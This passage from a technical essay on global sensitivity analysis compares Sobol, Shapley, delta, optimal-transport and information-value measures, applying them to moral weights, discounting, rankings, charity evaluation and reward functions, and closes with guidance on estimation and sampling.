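| w₂, w₁, w₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| w₂, w₃, w₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| w₃, w₁, w₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
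| w₃, w₂, w₁ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Shapley effects are simpler to calculate when the parameters are independent. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), each parameter's effect is then its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the original 100-year example, this gives 0.37 for the moral weight and 0.63 for the discount rate. Each value lies between that parameter's first-order and total-order indices, as Shapley effects must when parameters are independent. When parameters are dependent, the effects can fall outside that interval.

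Shapley effects divide up all of the variance, but they mix its causes together. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. The 0.208 for w₂ comes entirely from the constraint on the weights, while the moral weight's Shapley effect in V exceeds its first-order index by 0.09 entirely because of multiplication. A Shapley effect also doesn't show how much variance settling a parameter would remove. Learning w₁ removes all the variance of Y, although its Shapley effect is only 58%. Iooss and Prieur do consider Shapley effects useful for deciding which parameters to fix, because a value near zero rules out a significant contribution through either interaction or dependence.

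Critics also object that Shapley effects give credit to inputs that aren't in the formula. Iooss and Prieur show this with Y = X₁ and a second input correlated with X₁. With a correlation of 0.8, the second input gets a Shapley effect of 0.32. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit undesirable and proposes a different measure.

The objection is convincing for that example but weaker for weights that sum to one. With three such weights, Y = w₁ and Y = 1 − w₂ − w₃ are the same objective, though only the second formula contains w₂ and w₃. Whether a weight is "in the formula" therefore depends on how the objective is written, and a method that used only the inputs and outputs would give the same result for both versions.

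### Weight and influence

A score can vary because people disagree about the weights or because the plans being scored differ in the goods that the weights multiply. Analysts can calculate Sobol indices for either source of variation, and the two are easy to confuse. Indices for the weights show how much the objective depends on its designers' choices, while indices for the goods show which goods separate one plan from another once those choices are fixed.

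Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied the second kind in published league tables. They kept each table's weights fixed and calculated the first-order index of each indicator across the universities or countries in it. Their introductory example is a dean who gives publications, teaching and administration a weight of one third each. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the scores. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but the shares of uncorrelated indicators must sum to one, so the correct figure is 11%.)

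Rescaling the indicators to equal variances doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If the correlation between teaching and administration is 0.7, each has an index of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. A lecturer who is good at one tends to be good at the other, so their contributions to the score tend to rise and fall together.

The same thing happens in real rankings. The table shows four of the six indicators in the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking and all four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index.

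| Indicator | Weight | First-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Universities: opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Universities: opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Universities: teacher–student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Universities: citations per staff member | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Countries: life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Countries: adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Countries: enrolment in education | 0.11 | 0.81 |
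| Countries: GDP per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Employers' opinions have half the weight of the teacher–student ratio but a much higher sensitivity index. In the Human Development Index, the weights range from 0.11 to 0.33, but the sensitivity indices are nearly equal because countries that do well on one indicator usually do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic".

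They also asked whether different weights could produce the declared importance. For four of the five weighted averages they examined, doing so required at least one negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where two equally weighted components had sensitivity indices of roughly two thirds and less than a tenth.

These results are a fair criticism of a ranking whose publishers present the weights as measures of importance, but they are a weaker reason to change the weights in an ethical objective. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, as Paruolo and colleagues explain. If every available plan treats hens about equally well, hen welfare will have almost no influence on how the plans' scores differ, even if its weight is high. Raising the weight to increase that influence would make a hen's pain count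 for more just because the plans treat hens similarly.

A criterion can influence scores even when its weight is zero. *Variance-Based Analysis of Global Criteria Importance in the ESP-COMET Method* (Sałabun, Shekhovtsov and Wątróbski, 2025) examines a decision model in which an expert chooses an ideal value for each criterion, and options score higher the closer they are to that ideal. Weights are then derived by fitting a linear formula to the scores. In one example, the ideal values were 0.5 for the first criterion and 0.8 for the second, on scales from 0 to 1. The first criterion had a weight of 0 but a first-order index of 0.23. Its weight was 0 because scores rise as the criterion approaches 0.5 and fall by the same amount beyond it, so the best-fitting line is flat.

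With an ideal of 0.8 for both criteria, the weights and indices agreed. With two ideal points, the first criterion had the larger weight (0.65 against 0.35), but the second had the larger first-order index (0.35 against 0.23). This reversal is less certain than the first result because the two indices have reported uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.07. Sałabun and colleagues varied the criteria rather than the expert's ideal points, so these figures don't measure how much the scores depend on the expert's judgement.

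### Uncertainty about the formula

A Sobol analysis cannot detect a consideration that the objective leaves out. V has no term for the number of beneficiaries, so no index for V can show that the number matters. If a designer leaves hens out of an objective, the hens' moral weight isn't an input, and the remaining indices still account for 100% of the variance.

An analyst with a rival formula in mind can include the choice between the two formulas as another input. This input is set to 0 or 1 at random in each run and determines which formula calculates the output. Its Sobol indices then measure how much the choice of formula matters, alone and in combination with the other parameters.

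For example, some people discount hyperbolically, so that a benefit T years away keeps 1/(1 + ρT) of its value instead of exp(−ρT). The hyperbolic discount rate also starts at ρ, but it falls over time. At ρ = 1.5%, a benefit a century away keeps 40% of its value rather than 22%. Each cell of the table gives the first-order index, then the total-order index, when each formula has a probability of one half.

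| Input | ρ from 0% to 3% | ρ from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Moral weight | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.78 |
| Discount rate | 0.40, 0.54 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Switch between formulas | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.15, 0.21 |

With the wide range, the choice of formula hardly matters compared with the discount rate. But once the committee has narrowed the rate to 1–2%, the formula matters more than the remaining disagreement about the rate. Without the switch in the analysis, discounting would have looked nearly settled.

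Analysts seldom test the structure of a model in this way. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options models, which value the freedom to postpone, expand or abandon an investment. Only three examined how the results depended on the option itself. They recommend building models with several options, turning each on or off at random during the simulation, and running a global sensitivity analysis on the results. Builders of composite indices have similarly varied the rule for combining indicators and left out individual indicators.

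The probability assigned to each formula is part of the input distribution, so it affects the indices just as the range of ρ does. The formulas must also produce scores in the same units. Suppose both discounted exponentially, but one measured V in years of healthy life and the other in dollars, with each healthy year valued at $50,000. With ρ from 0% to 3%, the switch would have a first-order index of 0.29, even though both formulas discount in the same way.

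## Measuring the effect on decisions instead of scores

The switch between healthy years and dollars adds variance to V without changing how the plans compare. Similarly, a parameter that stretches or shifts all the scores together can add variance without changing the decision, because an agent that maximizes an objective acts only on how its options compare.

A fixed multiplier is harmless, but the multiplier may depend on a parameter that the analyst is varying, such as the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning. A plan that earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has an expected return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this return from 10 to 100. It also multiplies the expected returns of all other plans with a constant reward by ten, so the order of these plans stays the same.

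Suppose a plan is equally likely to earn 1 or 2 per step, its rival earns 1.5, and the discount factor γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. By itself, γ accounts for 78% of the variance of the plan's expected return, and its total-order index is 0.87. But the choice between the two plans depends only on whether the first one earns 1 or 2, so γ has an index of zero for the choice.

Multiplying each expected return by 1 − γ removes this effect, because it turns the sum of rewards into a weighted average reward per step. The discount factor still matters when rewards arrive at different times. A reward of 5 after 20 steps is worth 0.61 at γ = 0.9 and 4.09 at γ = 0.99, so it beats an immediate reward of 1 only at the higher γ.

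Shifts can mislead in the same way. Designers sometimes add small bonuses to a reward to guide an agent towards its goal. In potential shaping, they give each state s a potential Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a long run, the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this shifts the value of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that the best policies stay the same however the environment works. An analyst who treated the size of the bonuses as an uncertain parameter could therefore find a large index for a parameter that never changes the best policy.

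Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, for a given environment and discount factor, exactly when they differ only by a positive multiplier, potential shaping, and changes that leave the average reward of each action in each state unchanged. They also warn against comparing reward functions by the plain distance between their values. Rescaling can make this distance arbitrarily large without changing the order of policies, and two reward functions can be very close while ranking policies in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that first removes the shaping and rescales both functions to a standard size, so that it is zero exactly when the orders agree.

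Finding a common scale is harder when the uncertainty is about which ethical theory to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider an agent that adds up the scores from several theories, each multiplied by the probability that the theory is right. If one theory's scores are expressed in units a million times smaller, the numbers become a million times larger and dominate the sum. One remedy they propose is to divide each theory's scores by their typical spread across the available actions. They calculate this spread from the variance averaged over all the states the agent meets, so a theory can still count for more in decisions where its scores differ more between actions.

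### A benefit now or a larger one in a century

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by choosing an output closer to what the agent does. The difference in score between two options is unaffected by anything added to both, provided the unit of value stays the same in every run. A ranking or the option chosen also stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number, but neither shows how large a mistake is. The loss from choosing under the wrong weights measures the size of the mistake.

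Suppose an agent must choose between a benefit to a person now, worth 1, and a benefit five times as large to a being with moral weight w in 100 years. The later benefit is worth 5·w·exp(−100ρ), or 5V. As before, w ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and ρ from 0% to 3%.

The later option wins if the moral weight w is above 0.2·exp(100ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. Without discounting, w must be above 0.2. At a discount rate of 1%, it must be above 0.54, and at rates above 1.61% even a weight of 1 is too low. Over the whole range, the later option wins in 27% of cases.

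| Output | S_w | S_ρ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the later option, 5V | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Difference between the options, 5V − 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Whether the later option wins (1 or 0) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Loss from taking the benefit now | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The difference has the same indices as the score because the immediate benefit is worth 1 in every run. The interaction is twice as large for the choice as for the score. A high discount rate shrinks the effect of the moral weight on the score, but a rate above 1.61% removes its effect on the choice. Similarly, the discount rate can't change the choice if w is below 0.2.

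The total-order indices for the choice are 0.54 for the moral weight and 0.82 for the discount rate. A committee that looked only at the first-order index, S_w = 0.18, would therefore underestimate the moral weight's influence more for the choice than for the score.

The choice doesn't depend on the unit of value, but it treats a near tie the same as a large difference. If the earlier option is worth 1, the later one is chosen whether it is worth 1.01 or 5, although the wrong choice would lose 0.01 of value in the first case and 4 in the second.

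The last row of the table takes this loss into account. On average the later option is worth 0.79, so an agent that maximizes expected value takes the benefit now. This is a mistake in 27% of cases, where the loss is 5V − 1. The loss is zero in the other 73%, so the average over all cases is 0.26. The indices for the loss are almost the same as those for the choice, though that won't be true of every decision. A choice is a "mistake" here if it is wrong according to the weights that turn out to be right, or those that the people responsible eventually agree on.

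### What settling a parameter is worth

Regulators in Switzerland had to compare three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for measuring an input's effect on the decision directly. An uncertain input may change the estimated probability a lot without changing which site is best, while an input with a smaller effect on the probability may change the choice.

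The measure they recommend is the information value, also known as the expected value of partial perfect information. It is the average improvement in the result if the decision-maker learns one input before choosing:

Information value of Xᵢ = E[max over options of E(U | Xᵢ)] − max over options of E(U)

Here U is the value of an option's outcome. The analyst finds the best option for each possible value of Xᵢ, averages the values of those best options, and subtracts the value of the best option chosen without knowing Xᵢ. Straub and his co-authors also describe a simpler measure, the probability that learning Xᵢ changes the decision.

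| Parameter learned | Agent switches to the later option if | Probability of switching | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral weight w | w is above 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Discount rate ρ | ρ is below 0.92% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Both | 5V is above 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two measures rank the parameters differently in the choice between now and a century from now. Learning the moral weight changes the decision more often, but the average gain when it does is 0.29, compared with 0.64 for the discount rate. Learning only the moral weight also changes the decision more often than learning everything, because some of the changes are mistakes. For example, an agent that learns w = 0.8 switches to the later option, which is the wrong choice if ρ turns out to be 2%.

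Unlike Sobol indices, information values have a unit. Settling the discount rate is worth 0.19 of the benefit to a person now, so a committee can compare that value with the cost of the inquiry. However, the values of learning each parameter separately don't add up to the value of learning them all. Here they sum to 0.30, more than the 0.26 for learning both, and in other decisions the sum can be less than the value of learning them together.

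The inputs worth learning about may not affect the chosen option at all. Straub and colleagues work through a choice between three flood-type protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Adding expected damage brings the totals to €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the middle system is best. Learning the capacity of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because that system might turn out to be strong enough. Learning the capacity of the chosen system is worth only €81,000. A Sobol analysis of damage under the chosen system would give the cheapest system's capacity an index of zero.

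The first-order Sobol index is a scaled information value for a special kind of decision, in which the decision-maker names a number a and the loss is the squared distance between a and the output Y. The best choice is the mean of Y, which leaves an expected loss equal to the variance of Y. Learning Xᵢ lets the decision-maker name the conditional mean instead, which reduces the expected loss by Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]). Dividing this reduction by the variance of Y gives Sᵢ.

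Straub and colleagues conclude that the Sobol index suits decisions with this quadratic loss but may be a poor measure for others. It can still rank inputs usefully. When they let the decision-maker choose any capacity instead of one of three systems, the Sobol indices put the inputs in the same order as the information values, though the indices were all lower.

### Ranking eight charities

Charity evaluators face a version of this problem when they compare programmes that have different benefits. GiveWell bases its recommendations partly on a public spreadsheet that estimates the value of each dollar donated. Its inputs include moral weights, such as the value of preventing a young child's death compared with doubling someone's consumption for a year.

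In 2019 an independent analyst rebuilt the spreadsheet in code and replaced its single numbers with probability distributions. The model covered eight charities. The table gives their estimated values per $10,000, where doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1.

| Charity | Value per $10,000 | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World | 738 | Higher income |
| Sightsavers (deworming) | 394 | Higher income |
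| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 378 | Higher income |
| Malaria Consortium | 326 | Fewer child deaths |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 247 | Fewer child deaths |
| Helen Keller International | 223 | Fewer child deaths |
| The END Fund (deworming) | 222 | Higher income |
| GiveDirectly | 38 | Higher income |

The analyst gave every input a log-normal distribution with a 90% interval from 20% below GiveWell's best guess to 20% above it. The inputs included nearly everything in the spreadsheet that wasn't certain by definition, even the results of published medical trials, which GiveWell had not marked for users to adjust.

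Some moral weights were among the most influential inputs to each charity's own value per dollar. The value of GiveDirectly, which gives people cash, was most sensitive to the weight on higher consumption, the share of spending that reached recipients, the return recipients earned by investing the cash, and their consumption before the transfer. The value of Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme depended most on how much the supplements reduce child mortality, followed by the cost and number of treatment rounds.

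The analyst then asked which inputs affected the comparison between charities. This required a single number to measure how far each simulated set of results differed from the original, and there were three candidates.

- Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of charities whose order has reversed.
- Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each charity has moved.
- Angular distance treats the eight values as the coordinates of an arrow and measures the angle between the new arrow and the original one.

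If two neighbours swap places, the tau distance is 1 and the footrule distance is 2. If the last of the eight charities jumps to first place, the distances are 7 and 14. The analyst rescaled both distances to run from 0 to 1. The angle also responds to changes in the gaps between the charities' values, but it stays at zero if every value doubles.

Some simulated inputs reordered the charities. On all three distances, inputs specific to one charity mattered most, and many inputs that had dominated the separate estimates ranked lower. An input that raises every charity's value by the same proportion can't change their order. The four deworming charities share most of the evidence behind their estimates, so even an input that affects only those four cancels out when they are compared with one another.

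The moral weight w also cancels out of the choice between now and a century from now if both benefits go to hens. The immediate option is then worth w and the later one 5·w·exp(−100ρ), so for any positive w the later option scores higher whenever ρ is below 1.61%. The moral weight accounts for all the variance in the immediate option's score and has a total-order index of 0.29 for the difference between the two scores, but its index for the choice is zero.

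On the two distances based on rank, the most influential inputs were the yearly cost per person and the adjustment for how severe worm infections are, both for Sightsavers and the END Fund. This is probably because each charity is nearly tied with another. Sightsavers is only 4% ahead of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, and the END Fund is less than 1% behind Helen Keller International, so a small change in either charity's costs is enough to change the order. The same inputs ranked somewhat lower on the angle, which barely changes when two nearly equal charities swap places.

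The three distances produced noticeably different lists of important inputs. The tau distance between any two lists was between 0.36 and 0.43, whereas two random orderings would average 0.5. Some of the difference was noise, because the confidence intervals of many indices overlapped. The analyst measured sensitivity mainly with the delta index, which compares whole distributions, and Sobol indices gave a broadly similar order.

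None of the distances is ideal for a donor who gives everything to the top charity. A swap between sixth and seventh place counts as much as one between first and second, though only a change in first place would affect the donation. Which charity comes first is a better output for this donor.

The analyst described the exercise as a template for an analysis. It varied every input by the same ±20%, although nobody is equally unsure about the price of a bed net and the value of a life. Using the same range for every input keeps the analyst's opinions out, but the results then mostly reflect the structure of the spreadsheet.

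### Why GiveWell found that moral weights matter most

GiveWell had reached a different conclusion about its November 2017 recommendations. In *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?*, it reported that comparisons between charities with different kinds of benefit were most sensitive to moral weights. Estimates for deworming also depended heavily on the discount rate, doubts about whether a key study would replicate, and an adjustment for years of treatment.

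GiveWell varied its most uncertain inputs one at a time. Its staff and other contributors had entered their own values for these inputs, and GiveWell moved each input from the lowest contributor's value to the highest while holding the others at the median. The values for preventing the death of a child under five ranged from 8 to 100 times the value of doubling someone's income for a year.

The top of the contributors' range is 12.5 times the bottom, while the top of a ±20% band is 1.5 times the bottom. As a rough illustration, suppose the values of the three life-saving charities in the table are proportional to the weight on a child's death. Raising the weight by 20% moves Malaria Consortium past the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Raising it from the middle of the contributors' range to the top multiplies it by about 3.5 and puts all three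 charities ahead of Deworm the World. Lowering it from the middle to the bottom puts all three behind the END Fund.

The outputs also differed. GiveWell compared charities that save lives with charities that raise incomes, a comparison that depends on this weight. A distance across all eight charities also includes comparisons within each group, where the weight largely cancels out.

GiveWell's result is better evidence about the moral weights, because its ranges came from actual disagreement. But GiveWell changed one input at a time, so its analysis couldn't detect interactions. For example, a higher discount rate reduces the value of deworming, which changes how a given moral weight affects the ranking. GiveWell acknowledged that this method doesn't capture its full uncertainty and said it was considering using probability distributions. Running the 2019 code with the contributors' ranges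 would have combined the advantages of both analyses.

A weight that could reorder the charities might not do so at the values people commonly use. In an earlier post, GiveWell compared its staff's personal values with those of governments and health organizations, which often value a year of healthy life two to three times as much as a year of doubled income. Its initial analysis suggested that using these standard weights wouldn't change its overall view of its top charities.

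### Rare disasters and distributions with two peaks

Two very different risks can have nearly the same variance. Suppose input A adds 1 to a plan's score or subtracts 1, with equal probability. Input B has a 1% chance of subtracting 10 and otherwise does nothing. Their variances are 1 and 0.99, so each accounts for about half the variance of the score, but someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would care only about B.

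Variance also can't distinguish broad agreement from a split into two camps. If a plan scores 0.3 under half of all moral views and 0.7 under the other half, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A bell curve with most views close to 0.5 can have the same mean and standard deviation. A compromise at the mean would suit most people if the scores followed the bell curve, but nobody if they were split.

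An input can give the score's distribution two peaks without changing its mean. Suppose a plan's score is ΩZ, where the weight Ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the indicator Z is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For any fixed Ω, the score is either Ω or −Ω and its mean is zero, so Ω has a first-order index of zero, like the weights in the composite index. *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026), a study of groundwater maps, avoids variance-based indices because they can miss changes in the shape of a distribution. For independent inputs, this criticism applies only to first-order indices. The total-order index of Ω is 0.25, so a full Sobol analysis would detect its effect.

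### The delta index

Borgonovo's distribution-based measure is now usually called the delta index. Its formula is:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the output, and p(y | Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and half of that area is the amount of probability that shifts when Xᵢ becomes known. Averaging this amount over the possible values of Xᵢ gives an index between 0 and 1, which is zero only if the output is independent of Xᵢ.

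*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applies both Sobol indices and the delta index to a ten-input model of metal strength. Fixing one input at a certain value split the output's distribution into two peaks. That input ranked second on the Sobol indices and third on the delta index, and the leading inputs were closer together on the delta index.

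For V at 100 years, the delta index is 0.32 for the moral weight and 0.44 for the discount rate. Taking the logarithm of V leaves both values unchanged, although it reversed the ranking by first-order Sobol indices.

The delta index also works when inputs depend on one another, as *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) points out. But it doesn't separate interactions from individual effects, and according to *The f-Sensitivity Index*, densities are harder to estimate than variances.

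For rare disasters, the delta index is worse than variance because it measures how much probability moves but not how far. In the example with A and B, it is 0.50 for A and only 0.02 for B. An analyst worried about disasters should replace the score with a yes-or-no output, such as whether the score falls below −5. Only B can cause that, so its first-order Sobol index for this output is 1. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the delta index to yes-or-no events. The unscaled index for B is again 0.02, but this is now the highest value any input could have, because the event is so rare.

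### Optimal-transport indices

Optimal transport takes distance into account. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, it finds the way to reshape one into the other that minimizes the total squared distance the grains move. For a single output, the optimal plan matches the values of the two distributions in order, from lowest to highest.

In *gsaot*, Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) define an input's index as the average transport cost of turning the output's original distribution into its distribution once the input is known, divided by the average squared distance between two independent draws of the output. For a single numerical output, this divisor is twice the variance. The index is 0 if and only if the output is independent of the input, and 1 if and only if the input determines the output.

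| Measure | A: ±1, equally likely | B: −10 with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delta index | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Optimal-transport index | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The optimal-transport index also splits into three parts, which measure a parameter's effect on the mean, the spread and the remaining shape of the distribution. The mean part is half the first-order Sobol index. In the 100-year example, the mean part is 0.14 for the moral weight and 0.27 for the discount rate, and the spread part adds 0.13 and 0.20 respectively.

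Sobol indices estimated from a limited number of runs are above zero even for inputs that have no effect on the output. Chiani and colleagues suggest adding a dummy input, made of random numbers unrelated to the output, and treating any index close to the dummy's as possible noise. In a model of forest budworms with ten inputs, two inputs had indices of 0.58 and 0.22 for budworm density. Only one of the other eight had an index above the dummy's, and only slightly.

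The delta index suits outputs whose scale is arbitrary, such as a score used only to rank options. The optimal-transport index is better when distances matter, as they do for an agent that maximizes expected value. It is especially suitable when the output has several related parts, such as the values of all eight charities or the emissions pathways that Chiani and colleagues studied with RICE50+. Sobol indices are still better for separating interactions from individual effects.

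The choice of output can matter more than the choice of index. Borgonovo, Plischke and Savaré, in *Global sensitivity analysis via optimal transport*, analysed a simulator of a firm that assembles products to order. The inputs that drove uncertainty in its profit differed significantly from those that drove uncertainty in its inventory.

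## Computing the indices and what it costs

The 100-year example is simple enough to work out by hand, but most objectives are not, and some have no formula, only a program that returns a score. In those cases, an analyst has to estimate the indices from runs. A run is one calculation of the objective for one set of parameter values.

The standard method estimates the first-order and total-order indices of every parameter from a few thousand runs, because it uses most runs more than once. Computing a first-order index directly from its definition takes many more. For the moral weight w, an analyst could fix w, average the output over 1,000 discount rates, and repeat this for 1,000 values of w, which takes a million runs for that one parameter.

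### Two tables and a swapped column

1. Draw N random sets of parameter values and write them as the rows of table A, with one column per parameter.
2. Draw N more sets independently for table B.
3. For each parameter i, copy A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call this copy Aᵢ.
4. Run the objective on every row of every table.
5. Compare the outputs row by row.

Here are three rows for V = w·exp(−100ρ), where w ranges from 0 to 1 and ρ from 0% to 3%. The letter f denotes the output for a table.

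| Row | A: w, ρ | B: w, ρ | f(A) | f(B) | f(A_w) | f(A_ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.5% | 0.3, 2% | 0.485 | 0.041 | 0.182 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.2, 1% | 0.9, 0.2% | 0.074 | 0.737 | 0.331 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.6, 2.5% | 0.5, 1.2% | 0.049 | 0.151 | 0.041 | 0.181 |

In the first row, A_w takes w = 0.3 from B and keeps ρ = 0.5% from A, so its output is 0.3·exp(−0.5), or 0.182.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, describe a software package that offers four formulas for the first-order index and eight for the total-order index. By default it uses a first-order formula that Saltelli and co-authors published in 2010 and a total-order formula that Jansen published in 1999:

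Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)ⱼ [f(Aᵢ)ⱼ − f(A)ⱼ] / Var(Y)

STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A)ⱼ − f(Aᵢ)ⱼ]² / Var(Y)

Each sum runs over the rows j, and the outputs from A and B also supply the estimate of Var(Y).

Jansen's formula is easier to understand. Row j of A and row j of A_w have the same discount rate but independent moral weights. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. Half the average squared difference is therefore the variance that remains when only w is unknown, averaged over discount rates, and this is the numerator of ST_w.

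Row j of B and row j of A_w have the same moral weight and independent discount rates, so the average of f(B)·f(A_w) estimates the mean square of the conditional mean E[V | w]. Row j of A and row j of B are independent, so the average of f(B)·f(A) estimates the squared mean of V. Saltelli's formula subtracts the second average from the first to estimate the variance of the conditional mean, the numerator of S_w.

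With the exact variance of 0.0303, the three rows give total-order indices of 0.87 for w and 0.92 for ρ, compared with exact values of 0.46 and 0.72. Three rows are far too few for accurate estimates. The first-order estimates are 1.94 for w, which is impossible because an index cannot exceed 1, and 0.78 for ρ. The second row causes the impossible value because B happens to combine a high moral weight with a low discount rate there.

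Both formulas assume independent parameters. Swapping a single column would also break a set of weights that must sum to one.

### Counting the runs

Tables A and B need N runs each, and each of the k parameters adds another table of N runs, so the total is N(k + 2). With N = 1,024 and ten parameters, that is 12,288 runs. These might take seconds in a spreadsheet, but if each run means training a system for an hour, they would occupy one machine for 512 days.

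Second-order indices need k more tables, each a copy of B with one column taken from A. Corresponding rows in the copy of A with column i from B and the copy of B with column j from A match only in parameters i and j, so comparing their outputs gives the joint effect of that pair. The total rises to N(2k + 2) runs, or 22,528 in the same example. SALib, a Python package for sensitivity analysis, uses this scheme.

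The extra runs are worthwhile when the total-order indices greatly exceed the first-order ones. Puy and colleagues tested a model of animal population growth that had three uncertain inputs. The first-order indices summed to 0.26, and the interaction between the growth rate and the initial population accounted for 67% of the variance.

Grouping the parameters reduces the number of runs. Swapping all of a group's columns together gives the indices for the whole group with only one additional table. If ten weights fall into three groups, such as weights for people, animals and future generations, the calculation needs five tables, or 5,120 runs in total.

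An analyst could also use runs on more independent tables than A and B. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2020) found that the two-table design outperformed designs with more tables. Allocating more of the runs to the most important parameters also improved the estimates.

### Sobol sequences

The rows can be chosen using a Sobol sequence, which is a list of points that fills a space evenly. It is named after the same person as the Sobol index, which is a share of variance, but each can be used without the other.

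Random points leave gaps and clusters, but a Sobol sequence places new points in the gaps between earlier ones. In one dimension it begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875. To build the tables for k parameters, the analyst generates one sequence in 2k dimensions and uses the first k columns for A and the rest for B. The analyst then converts each column from the range 0 to 1 to the parameter's own distribution, which for the discount rate means multiplying by 3%.

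The coverage is most even when the number of points is a power of two, so N is often 1,024 or 4,096. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, requires N to be a power of two for this calculation.

The first few points of the sequence may add no information. In a four-parameter example from Puy and colleagues, the first three rows of A and B are identical, so swapping columns changes nothing. Skipping the start of the sequence avoids the repetition, but SALib's documentation warns that careless skipping may reduce accuracy and recommends skipping a number of points that is itself a power of two. SALib's newer sampler scrambles the sequence at random by default, which also breaks up the repeats.

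Puy and colleagues consider Sobol sequences the safest choice for an objective whose behaviour is unknown. Ordinary random numbers may do better when interactions among many parameters are important.

### How far to trust an estimate

With random rows and N = 1,024, the standard error is about 0.04 for both S_w and ST_w in the 100-year example. An estimate of S_w could therefore be 0.20 or 0.35 when the exact value is 0.28. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

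For most objectives the analyst has to estimate the error from the runs themselves, usually with a bootstrap, which needs no new runs of the objective. The computer draws N rows at random from the existing N, allowing repeats and keeping all the outputs from a row together, and recalculates the indices. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

Puy and colleagues applied the bootstrap to a standard test function with eight inputs, using 10,240 runs. The leading input had an estimated first-order index of 0.724, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.85, and a total-order index of 0.80, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.87. Because the intervals overlap, they don't show whether this input interacts with others, although the exact formula shows that it does. The first-order estimate was much closer to the exact value of 0.716 than the width of its interval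 suggests, probably because the bootstrap treats the rows as random, while rows from a Sobol sequence are more evenly spread than random ones.

A dummy parameter provides another check, but it can give a different result from the bootstrap. In the population model, the environment's carrying capacity had a total-order index of 0.19, with a bootstrap interval from 0.16 to 0.21. The dummy's index was about 0.5, so Puy and colleagues called the capacity indistinguishable from the approximation error. The dummy test looks too strict here, because the capacity's first-order index was 0.11, clearly above zero, and a total-order index can't be smaller than the first-order one.

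A negative estimate is a sign of sampling error, because a true Sobol index can't be negative. Saltelli's first-order formula can give negative values because it subtracts one average from another. SciPy's documentation attributes them to numerical error and suggests using more points. Jansen's total-order formula can't give negative values because it adds up squares.

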